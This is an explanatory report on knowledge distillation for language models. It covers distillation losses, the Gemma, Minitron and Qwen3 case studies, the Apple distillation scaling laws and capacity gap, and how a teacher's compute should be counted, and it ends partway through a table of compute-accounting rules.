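Many developers mix the two kinds of target. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write the combined loss as

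$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \tau^2 \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of distillation. $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, it differs from the distillation loss above only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so both losses give the same gradients. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients at higher temperatures. Some developers use the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions and mainly penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution.

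Real vocabularies are much larger than three tokens, which makes the teacher's outputs hard to handle. Gemma 3, Google's 2025 family of small open models, has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 256 of the teacher's logits for each training token, setting the probability of all others to zero and rescaling the sampled probabilities. Even so, 14 trillion training tokens require about 3.6 quadrillion teacher values. *T5Gemma 2* (2025), which covers a related family, dropped distillation because loading this data added too much overhead.

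### The same training with and without a teacher

For *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind trained two 2-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each, one on the text alone and one with the next-token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it. The team estimated that 500 billion tokens was already ten times the compute-optimal amount, so the teacher helped at a point where extra text brings diminishing returns.

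The team also measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, for three smaller students of the same teacher. Distillation lowered it from 23 to 21 for a model with 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 for one with 400 million, and from 17 to 15 for one with a billion. The 400-million-parameter student matched an undistilled model two and a half times its size. The largest student's loss fell by about 0.13, close to what the loss law predicts Llama 3 8B gained from training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 160 billion, though the models and texts differ. Because the perplexities are whole numbers, the true fall could be from 0.06 to 0.19, and the figures are too imprecise to tell whether larger students gain more or less than smaller ones.

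This is good evidence that a small model learns more from each token when it has a teacher, because both runs of the 2B model used the same size and token count. But the run with a teacher used more compute. By the usual formula, training the student took $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and running the teacher over the same text would take another $7 \times 10^{21}$, not counting the teacher's own training.

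DistilBERT used 3 percent of BERT's training compute, but that figure covers only the student. Epoch AI divides the compute used in distillation into three parts: training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce logits. For someone who already has BERT, needing only the first is a large saving. Someone starting from nothing would also have to train BERT, and would use at least 103 percent of BERT's training compute in total.

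### Training on text the teacher has written

A student can also learn without access to the teacher's logits. The developer uses the teacher to generate textbooks, worked solutions or answers to questions, then trains the student on them like any other text. In the example above, a teacher sampling at a temperature of 1 would write "tea" 72 percent of the time and "coffee" 27 percent. On average, these samples give the student the same target as the full distribution, but each sample shows only one token, so learning takes more text.

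Matching a teacher's logits requires the teacher and student to have compatible vocabularies, but a student can train on text from any model, including one available only as a paid service. The developer can also choose the subjects and discard wrong answers, so the training text can be better than the teacher's typical output.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team used this method to generate trillions of tokens of pre-training text with earlier Qwen models, including specialists in mathematics and code. Another model extracted text from PDF documents, and another cleaned it up. Qwen3-8B, one of the most overtrained models in the earlier tables, is therefore partly distilled as well. Its $6ND$ estimate includes the compute used to train on the synthetic text but not the compute used to write it. Microsoft's phi-4 relied unusually heavily on synthetic text.

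Teacher-written text is also common in post-training. The Gemma 2 models learned to follow instructions mainly from answers written by a larger model.

### Pruning a large model and then distilling into it

In the methods so far, the student can start from random parameters. Pruning instead makes the student from the teacher by removing the parts that matter least. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA used this approach to produce the Minitron models from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens.

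The team first ran 1,024 text samples through the model and recorded how strongly each component responded. The components were neurons, attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) and embedding channels (the numbers that represent each token inside the network). They ranked the components and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Since many combinations of cuts give the same total size, they retrained fewer than 20 candidates on about 1.8 billion tokens each and kept the best. Finally, they trained the pruned model to match the original.

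Retraining on 1.8 billion tokens changed which pruning method looked best. Removing only neurons and attention heads did less damage at first than also removing embedding channels, but after retraining the second option had the lower loss, 2.05 against 2.10. Removing whole layers gave 2.16. A network of similar size trained from random parameters on the same number of tokens had a loss of 3.95, so most of the early advantage comes from the inherited parameters. This difference would shrink with more training, because such a short run favours a model that starts with trained parameters.

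The table compares the final 8-billion-parameter Minitron with its teacher and with Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model trained from scratch.

| | Nemotron-4 15B (teacher) | Minitron 8B | Nemotron-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| Compute of its own training run (6ND) | 7.5 × 10²³ | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
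| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 20.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 58.8 | 52.6 | 52.8 |

Minitron 8B did better than Nemotron-3 8B on most tests with a fortieth of the training tokens. But the comparison is not controlled, because Nemotron-3 came from an earlier generation. Minitron's final retraining also used a second set of training data, which may explain how the student beat its teacher in mathematics.

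The NVIDIA team puts the saving for the whole family of 15-, 8- and 4-billion-parameter models at a factor of 1.8. This is far below 40 because it includes training the largest model. A $6ND$ count gives about the same factor if the two smaller models would otherwise have needed 8 trillion tokens each. If they had needed only 3.8 trillion each, as Nemotron-3 8B did, the factor would be about 1.4.

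Other developers have since adopted the recipe. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes cutting Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion parameters and again reports better results from narrowing the network than from removing layers. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) adapts the method to a Polish model and trains the student only on the teacher's probabilities, not on the actual next token.

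Meta took a similar approach with its smallest models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), citing Meta's account, reports that Meta pruned Llama 3.1 to create Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, then trained them by distillation. The paper gives the teacher's size as 70 billion parameters. For these two models, $6ND$ leaves out both the teacher's compute and the compute used to train the parameters they inherited.

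Meta appears to have pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B without a teacher, so the base model's benchmark scores are reasonable evidence about the effects of overtraining. Scores for the instruction-following version also reflect post-training that used the 405-billion-parameter model.

### Scoring the student's own answers

A student trained only on text from people or the teacher isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. When it generates text, each token depends on what it has already written, so an early mistake can lead to situations that the training text rarely covers. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own output instead. The student answers a question, the teacher computes its own probabilities at each position in that answer, and the developer adjusts the student's probabilities towards them. The teacher can process all the tokens in the answer together, which uses computer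 chips far more efficiently than generating one token at a time.

The Qwen Team used this as the second phase of what it calls strong-to-weak distillation. In the first phase, the smaller Qwen3 models train on answers written by larger ones. In the second, the smaller models generate their own answers and learn to match the logits of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. The team later reused both phases for models that process images, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes.

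To test the second phase, the team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first phase and trained it further with either on-policy distillation or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries problems and gets a reward for good answers. Both methods used only mathematics and code questions. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

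| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results on all five tests with a tenth of the GPU hours, probably because it provides more feedback. The teacher provides a target at every token, while a reward for a correct solution is one number for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens, so it takes many attempts to identify which steps helped.

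The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also makes a stronger claim, that distillation expands what the student can solve at all. With 64 attempts per question, the share of AIME problems solved at least once rose from 90.0 to 93.3 percent for 2024 and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent for 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. This is weak evidence, because AIME has 30 questions a year and each rise is therefore only one more question.

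The GPU hours cover only the last stage of the student's training. The teachers had already gone through reinforcement learning, which raised the flagship's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. The experiment shows that copying a skill from a model that already has it takes less compute than discovering it through reinforcement learning.

### What Google discloses about the Gemma models

The released Gemma models are distilled and heavily overtrained. The *Gemma 2* report describes distillation as a way to simulate training on more tokens than are available. The parameter counts in the table include embeddings but leave out the image-processing part of Gemma 3.

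| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Student-only compute (6ND) | Teacher in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 770 | 3.1 × 10²² | Yes, not named |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | 870 | 4.4 × 10²³ | Yes, apparently a 27B model |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2 billion | 13 trillion | 480 | None (2.1 × 10²⁴ for its own run) | No |
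| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²² | Yes, not named |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9 billion | 4 trillion | 1,030 | 9.3 × 10²² | Yes, not named |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.8 billion | 12 trillion | 1,020 | 8.5 × 10²³ | Yes, not named |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.0 billion | 14 trillion | 520 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes, not named |
| Gemma 4 (five sizes) | 2.3 to 31 billion | Not disclosed | – | – | Not disclosed |

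Gemma 2 2B averaged 50.0 on eight benchmarks after training on 2 trillion tokens, while its predecessor averaged 44.0 after training on 3 trillion. The Gemma Team takes this as confirmation that distillation works. This result is weaker evidence than the 500-billion-token experiment, because the team also changed the architecture between the two generations. The 27B teacher in the table is inferred from a remark about the team's "target distillation from 27B to 9B".

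Even the largest Gemma 3 model had a teacher, so the teacher probably came from outside the family. Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, which would make it easy to match a Gemini model's logits, but Google does not identify the teacher or give its size. In the one experiment the team reports on teacher size, a student did better with a small teacher after short training, but better with a large one after longer training. This result is relevant to the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student.

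Google disclosed less about Gemma 4. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes pre-training only as similar to Gemma 3's. That suggests distillation, since every Gemma 3 model used it, but the report doesn't mention distillation, a teacher or a token count. It lists the number of chips used for each model, such as 4,096 for the smallest, but not the training time needed to estimate compute. The model card from Google DeepMind describes the kinds of training data but not the amount. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the student's training compute, with or without the teacher's.

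The gains are large. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has 2.3 billion effective parameters, a count that excludes large lookup tables. Google says it roughly matches Gemma 3 27B. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026), an independent evaluation, E2B scored 15 on an index of overall ability and Gemma 3 27B scored 10. Part of the gain comes from E2B's thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Google's model card lists the Gemma 3 scores as coming from a model without this mode. E2B leads in competition mathematics, 37.5 percent to 20.8, but trails 60.0 to 67.6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that also tests knowledge.

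### What students fail to inherit

Factual recall seems harder to pass on than reasoning. He et al. tested this with 1-billion-parameter students and teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, all from the open OLMo 2 family. Some students started from random parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued for another 60 billion. Developers use this later stage, called mid-training, to improve particular skills with carefully chosen text. Both groups trained on the same mixture of data.

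For student models trained from scratch, moderate distillation with the standard loss improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, it still improved reasoning, but no combination of teacher size, loss and distillation strength matched ordinary training on factual recall. The same pattern appeared in a second model family.

They trace the problem to the teacher's confidence. Teachers gave concentrated probabilities for mathematics and instructions, and more scattered ones for general web text. To see how this affected the learning of facts, they sorted questions by how scattered the teacher's probabilities were at the start of the answer. By the end of ordinary pre-training, the student had learned 67 percent of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most confident, and only 5 percent in the fifth where it was least confident. The facts left to learn in mid-training were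 therefore mostly those the teacher was least confident about, which probably include many rare facts.

The combined loss shows why an unsure teacher slows learning. At a temperature of 1, the target for the correct token is

$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha\,p_T(x).$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the teacher gives a rare name a probability of 2 percent. The target is then 0.51 instead of 1, so a student that gives the name almost no probability gets about half the usual push towards it. He et al. measured pushes about half the usual size for the fifth of facts with the lowest confidence.

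Applying distillation only to tokens where the teacher was confident, and the ordinary training loss to the rest, recovered most of the lost performance. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, reasoning scores were 71 percent higher than with ordinary training, and factual recall was only one percentage point lower. After post-training, the gap in recall disappeared and reasoning scores were still 32 percent higher. So at least part of what students fail to learn from the teacher depends on how developers distil, not on the size of the student.

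Size probably matters too. Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, close to Gemini 2.0 Pro's 91.8. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, it scored 10.0 and Gemini scored 44.3. Distillation alone does not explain that gap, because Gemma 2 27B, which had no teacher in pre-training, scored 9.2. Gemma 2 27B scored 55.6 on MATH, so Gemma 3 improved on a model of the same size by 33 points in mathematics but by less than one in factual recall. Changes in post-training explain some of the gain in mathematics, but neither those changes nor the teacher improved factual recall much.

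Gemma 4 E2B scored −24 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, while the 31-billion-parameter model scored −45. This doesn't show that the smaller model knows more, because the test deducts points for wrong answers, and a model that knows less can still score higher by declining to answer more often.

Students may not inherit much of the teacher's internal organisation either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* examines a pattern in how small models internally represent true and false statements from different categories. The researchers predicted that shared ancestry would explain why the pattern recurs across models. But two models trained without a teacher fitted the pattern better than Gemma 2 2B and both Llama models, which had learned from a teacher.

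Evidence on robustness is thinner, and none of it compares distilled and undistilled models that are otherwise alike. On RULER, a test of using information from long inputs, Qwen3-8B scored 96.3 at 4,000 tokens, close to the Qwen3 flagship's 97.7. At 128,000 tokens it scored 77.4, while the flagship scored 90.6. The 8B model's weakness on long inputs is more likely to come from its size than from distillation transferring the skill only under easy conditions. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model scored 85.1 at the longer length, almost the same as Qwen3-32B at 85.6, and Qwen2.5-7B from the previous generation scored only 55.1.

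## Does distillation still save compute when the teacher is counted?

The comparisons in the last section mostly gave the distilled model and its rival the same text, so the run with a teacher used more compute. A stricter test also gives ordinary training the teacher's compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, from researchers at Apple, ran that test and found that if a suitable teacher already exists, distillation gives a better small model for the same compute, up to a budget that grows with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training gives the lower loss.

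### The experiments and the law

The Apple team trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on up to 512 billion tokens. Teachers and students were trained on different parts of C4, a public collection of English web pages. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, with no weight on the token that actually came next. That choice probably matters little, because in a separate check the student's loss stayed almost flat as long as the teacher's probabilities had more than half the weight, unless the teacher was very weak.

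A student's loss could depend on its own size $N_S$, its distillation tokens $D_S$, the teacher's size $N_T$ and the teacher's training tokens $D_T$. The team used three sets of runs to separate these effects:

- Six teachers, with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters and 20 training tokens for each, taught students of many sizes. Within each of four compute budgets, a larger student got fewer tokens.
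- Four students, with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters and 20 tokens for each, learned from teachers that divided four compute budgets between size and text in different ways.
- Ten teachers taught students of five sizes, each at four or more ratios of tokens to parameters, to cover as wide a range as possible.

When the team varied the teacher, equally good teachers produced equally good students. It made no difference whether the teacher was large and briefly trained or small and trained for longer. $N_T$ and $D_T$ therefore matter only through the teacher's loss, $L_T$, and the law needs three inputs:

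$$L_S = L_T + K\,Q^{\gamma'}, \qquad Q = A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}, \qquad K = L_T^{-c_0}\Big[1+\big(L_T/(d_1 \tilde L_S)\big)^{1/f_1}\Big]^{-c_1 f_1}.$$

In this formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an imitation error. The term $Q$ resembles the ordinary loss law, so a larger student trained on more tokens imitates better. The factor $K$ increases the error as the teacher improves relative to the student. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are constants that the team fitted to 697 runs. Predictions were within about one percent of the measured losses, including for models stronger than those used in the fit.

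The formula wrongly implies that a student can never beat its teacher, because the imitation error is always positive. In some of the runs, a student larger than its teacher did beat it. The team reports that this happens only when distillation data is limited, and that with enough tokens the larger student ends up matching the teacher.

### The capacity gap

As a teacher improves, its loss $L_T$ falls but the imitation error rises. Past some point the error rises faster than $L_T$ falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. The table applies the fitted law to a student with 198 million parameters distilled on 128 billion tokens. Each teacher is trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

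| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 2.48 |
| 546 million parameters | 2.51 | 2.54 |
| 1.82 billion | 2.25 | 2.45 |
| 7.75 billion | 2.00 | 2.47 |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 1.74 | 2.52 |

The smallest teacher is worse than none because the student would outperform it with ordinary training. The 70-billion-parameter teacher is also worse than none, but it is far larger than any the team tested. The difference between the two middle teachers is smaller than the law's typical error, so the table alone would be weak evidence that a better teacher can produce a worse student. The stronger evidence is that the team saw this happen in actual training runs.

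*Distillation Scaling Laws* also proves that the gap exists in a simple mathematical setting. Teacher and student each build a function from a fixed list of components. The teacher can use the first $m$ and the student the first $n$, and each has a cap on the overall size of its coefficients. While $m$ is below $n$, a more capable teacher produces a better student. Once $m$ exceeds $n$, the teacher may have to shrink the coefficients on the shared components to make room for components the student cannot use. A student that copies the shrunken coefficients is then further from the true function.

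In an experiment with small networks on an artificial lookup task, a student got worse not only when its teacher grew too wide but also when a teacher of fixed width trained on too much data. This is why the law compares losses rather than parameter counts.

### Four ways to count the teacher

Let $F(N)$ be the compute that a model with $N$ parameters needs for a forward pass on one token. The total compute is then

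$$C = 3F(N_S)\,D_S + F(N_T)\left(\delta_{\text{logits}}\,D_S + 3\,\delta_{\text{training}}\,D_T\right).$$

The first term is the compute for the student's training run, equivalent to three forward passes per token. The teacher needs one forward pass per student token to produce the logits, and the equivalent of three per token for its own training. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the budget includes that part of the teacher's compute and 0 if it doesn't. With $F(N) \approx 2N$, the first term is the familiar $6ND$. The Apple team used a more exact version that includes attention and the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, because both take a significant share of compute in small models.

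The compute total can include the teacher's training, the computation of its logits, both, or neither. Neither counts when, for example, a developer already has a model and has stored its logits. Only the logits count when a trained teacher exists but still has to process the student's training text. Only the teacher's training counts when a developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored logits for many students. Both count when a developer trains a teacher for just one student.

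Suppose a teacher with 1.82 billion parameters trains on 36.4 billion tokens, then teaches a student with 546 million parameters on 10.9 billion tokens. The law predicts a student loss of 2.42, which matches the team's measurement for a pair of these sizes. The table shows the loss the same small model would reach through ordinary training with the same compute, calculated using $F(N) = 2N$ and the team's loss law for ordinary training.

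| Compute included | Total (FLOP) | Tokens it buys in ordinary training | Loss from ordinary training | Loss from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 10.9 billion | 2.51 | 2.42 |
| Plus teacher's logits | 7.6 × 10¹⁹ | 23 billion | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| Plus teacher's training, logits free | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 132 billion | 2.31 | 2.42 |
| Plus both | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 144 billion | 2.30 | 2.42 |

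Distillation is clearly ahead when the teacher is free. Counting the compute for the teacher's logits removes nearly all of that advantage, and counting the teacher's training reverses it. This pair of models is only an illustration, and a developer could choose a better one, so the Apple team searched for the best teacher and the best number of tokens in each case. Distillation still gave a lower loss at modest budgets when the teacher was free or only its logits counted. When the teacher's training counted, ordinary training gave a lower loss for every student size, except at very large budgets, where the two methods were about equal.

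The best teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only the compute for producing logits counts, the best teacher is small and heavily overtrained, because a smaller teacher takes less compute to run. If the teacher's training counts but the logits are stored, a compute-optimal teacher is best. If both count, the best teacher at large budgets is only slightly larger than the student. For students under about 3 billion parameters and budgets above $10^{25}$ FLOP, most of the compute is then split equally between training the student and running the teacher.

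Storing the teacher's logits can also take a lot of space. The team estimates that saving every probability for all of C4, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, would take 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, but giving the actual next token 30 percent of the weight removed almost all of that increase.

### The budget at which ordinary training catches up

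Even if the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation stops helping once there is enough training text. Distillation changes how a student learns but not which functions a network of its size can compute, and with that much text ordinary training finds the best of those functions. A distilled student does as well only if its teacher is exactly the right strength, because a weaker teacher provides poor training targets and a stronger one is too hard to imitate.

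If we don't count the compute for the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher in the table above, the fitted law predicts that ordinary training overtakes distillation at about 280 billion tokens for the 198-million-parameter student and about 520 billion for the 1.82-billion-parameter student. These crossing points correspond to $3 \times 10^{20}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. They are loose estimates, because the two losses are so close near the crossing that a one percent error in either could move it by more than a factor of two.

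*Distillation Scaling Laws* says in its main text that larger models are more likely to benefit from distillation, and in an appendix that weaker students benefit more. These claims can both be true because the comparisons hold different things fixed. At 20 tokens per parameter, the law predicts that distilling from the 7.75-billion-parameter teacher lowers the loss by 0.25 for the 198-million-parameter student but by only 0.07 for the 1.82-billion-parameter student. The small student has trained on just 4 billion tokens at that point, so its loss can still fall a lot. If each student instead trains with $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the small one trains on 2.5 trillion tokens and its loss ends up 0.02 higher than with ordinary training, while the large one's is still 0.01 lower.

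Another passage is harder to reconcile with the paragraph just before it, where the team states that ordinary training is always more efficient when the teacher's training and logits are both counted. In this passage, the team reports that with both counted, distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2 takes about half the compute of ordinary training, and distilling a 500-million-parameter student to 2.4 takes about three quarters.

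The team's own formulas support the earlier paragraph. Training a 10-billion-parameter model directly to a loss of 2.2 takes about $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, half of which is $5.7 \times 10^{20}$. The law requires a teacher with a loss below 2.2, and training even a compute-optimal one would take about $6.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, which exceeds that half before the student's training begins. The same problem arises in the 500-million-parameter example. The reported savings probably apply to a case in which the teacher's training compute is not counted.

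### Does ordinary training have to win?

The Apple team thinks the result should be expected, because otherwise distillation could "outperform direct maximum likelihood optimization" with the same total compute. Direct maximum likelihood optimization is ordinary training, which adjusts the model to make the training text as probable as possible.

This argument is good if text is unlimited, but it isn't a proof when the budget is finite. Ordinary training then stops well short of the best function the network could compute, so any method that makes faster progress, such as a better optimiser, can beat it. Since the teacher's probabilities are a less noisy target than single tokens, a student might in principle save more compute than its teacher used.

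*Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) shows how large that saving can be in an artificial language where each token depends only on the one before. A student with a perfect teacher needs to see each token only once, because the teacher then supplies the probability of every possible next token. Without a teacher, the student needs to see each token on the order of $p/\epsilon^2$ times, where $p$ is the number of possible next tokens and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. With 10 possible next tokens and an error of 0.1, that is about a thousand times.

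But the perfect teacher has to learn from the same noisy text, and its training takes 84 percent of the total compute in the 1.82-billion-parameter example. A teacher trained with less compute would be a worse guide. So the case for ordinary training depends on the measurements. These cover students that start from random parameters and learn from C4, and the law does not cover pruned students.

### Other data, benchmarks and better teachers

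The Apple study provides little evidence about reasoning. Loss closely tracked the students' scores on ordinary English benchmarks, but nearly all the models scored close to chance on MMLU and GSM8K because C4 is poor training data for those benchmarks. The team also did not test students trained on text written by a teacher.

Goyal and colleagues tested students on more of these skills. They trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained two 1-billion-parameter students on the same tokens, one with the teacher and one without. The distilled student did better on most standard tasks, so the benefit does not come only from the teacher being trained on more text. The Apple law predicts almost the same loss for both students, about 2.14. Either the crossing point comes later with this data, or distillation improves benchmark scores in ways that loss on web text doesn't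 measure.

This test did not hold compute equal. By the usual approximations, the student's own training took $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, producing the teacher's logits would take another $1.6 \times 10^{22}$, and the teacher's training took $4.8 \times 10^{22}$. The same total compute could have trained a 1-billion-parameter model on almost 12 trillion tokens without a teacher.

Distillation helped most when students could make several attempts. After 125 billion tokens, a student of Llama 3.1 8B solved about 28 percent of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 23 percent for an ordinary model that was slightly better on a single try. With more weight on the teacher, the student also beat an ordinary model trained on twice as much text, again in 16 tries. Goyal's team attributes this to the teacher showing several valid continuations where the text shows only one. Ordinary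 training still takes less compute, at $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP with the doubled text, while the distilled run needs $2.75 \times 10^{21}$ even without counting the teacher's training.

Goyal and colleagues object to this accounting because developers can produce logits on cheaper chips or save them while training the teacher. They also expect text to become scarcer than compute. Cheaper chips lower the price of the logits but not the number of operations. Saving logits while the teacher trains removes the compute for producing them from the total, but the early logits are too poor to use, and the teacher's training still counts. The scarcity of text is a stronger objection, because developers would then need to save text more than compute.

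In the same experiments, as training approached a trillion tokens, the distilled students fell behind on finding a fact in a long passage and on answering from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. Average loss would hide this weakness. Both tasks depend on copying a particular token from earlier in the text. Because only one token is right, the teacher's predictions add no useful information, and they add noise if the teacher is imperfect. Turning off distillation for the 15 percent of tokens where the teacher was most certain recovered part of the lost performance. He and colleagues, whose work on factual recall appears in the previous section, recommend nearly the opposite, distilling only where the teacher is confident. The best choice may depend on whether the developer cares more about factual recall or copying.

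A teacher's usefulness also seems to depend on more than its loss. Goyal's team compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B as teachers: the base model, one trained to follow instructions and one trained by reinforcement learning to reason. The reasoning model produced the best students, even on general knowledge and commonsense tests. Neither kind of extra training aims to lower loss on web text, so the Apple law gives no reason to expect this result.

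Google's experiment with Gemma 2 points the same way. Its 2-billion-parameter student gained 7.4 points on average from a 7-billion-parameter teacher over 500 billion tokens. Under the Apple law, a teacher of similar size would stop helping at roughly that number of tokens, even if its compute weren't counted. Apple's teacher was trained on only 155 billion tokens of C4, while Google's was probably trained on far more text of better quality, so the law may underestimate how much a well-trained teacher can help. But none of this shows that such a teacher would save enough compute on a single student to offset the compute used to train it.

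It is also uncertain whether the Apple study's findings hold at larger scales. Its largest student training runs used around $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, while training Gemma 2 9B took over a hundred times that, not counting the teacher.

### When text is the limit

In all the Apple comparisons, ordinary training can use the teacher's compute to train on more text. When there is no more text, the compute has to go to repeating the existing text or training a larger model, and these may not help much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

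Their best ordinary model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, after they tuned the number of passes through the text and how strongly training held the parameters close to zero. Larger models did better, but a curve fitted to four sizes levelled off at 3.43. The team then trained eight 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their logits. This ensemble had a loss of 3.32. Finally, they generated new text with the ensemble and trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original. The student's loss was 3.36, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain.

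| Model trained on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best ordinary model, 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| Ordinary model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 |
| One 300-million-parameter student of the ensemble | 3.36 |

Here, distillation does better even counting all of the teacher's compute. The ensemble took at least eight times the compute of one of its members, but the fitted curve predicts that ordinary training could not reach a loss of 3.36 with any amount of compute. So the Apple team's argument about maximum likelihood fails when text is scarce. A teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student. When a single 300-million-parameter model wrote the extra text, a new model of the same size matched the loss of 3.43 that the curve predicts for a model of unlimited size.

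This may also explain a disagreement that the Apple team left open. Beyer and colleagues found in 2022 that distillation for image recognition works best over very long training, the reverse of Apple's result. *Distillation Scaling Laws* notes that Beyer's team made many passes over a small set of images, while the Apple students saw little repeated text.

There is also some theoretical support for distilling ensembles. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) studies models that learn to write out reasoning step by step. Its method trains several models and takes a majority vote. The number of training examples it needs does not grow with the length $T$ of the reasoning, but the number of models grows slowly, as $\log_2(2T/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. For reasoning of 10,000 tokens and a one percent chance of failure, that means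 21 models. The paper proves that the number of examples scales the same way for a single student trained on the ensemble's answers to new questions. The theorem covers only the number of examples, so it does not show whether training 21 models and a student is a good use of compute.

Kim and colleagues also tried ensembles on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight 3-billion-parameter models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three benchmarks, slightly above the 39.2 percent of one model trained on 73 billion tokens. The researchers did not distil that ensemble, so it is unclear how much of the gain one small model could keep.

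The main distillation result comes from training on 200 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of what Gemma 3 1B was trained on. Google gave limited text as a reason for distilling Gemma 2, but Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 18 times as much text as Google used for Gemma 2 2B, so it is doubtful that Google had run out of text.

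## How should a teacher's compute be divided among its students?

The Apple team's compute equation counts each part of the teacher's compute either in full or not at all. That is enough for one teacher with one student, but developers often train several students from the same teacher and also sell access to it, so only a fraction of the teacher's compute could reasonably count toward each student. Nobody has settled how to set that fraction. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute even for a single model. The choice of rule can change the total for a small model by a factor of 70.

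### One student, five totals

In an invented example, a developer trains a teacher with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The developer then distils it into ten students, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training one student takes $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and running the teacher over those 2 trillion tokens to produce logits takes another $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The teacher also processes 100 trillion tokens for paying customers.

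| Rule | Teacher compute charged to one student (FLOP) | Student's total (FLOP) | Multiple of student-only compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge nothing | 0 | 9.6 × 10²² | 1 |
| Charge the logits | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²³ | 3.9 |
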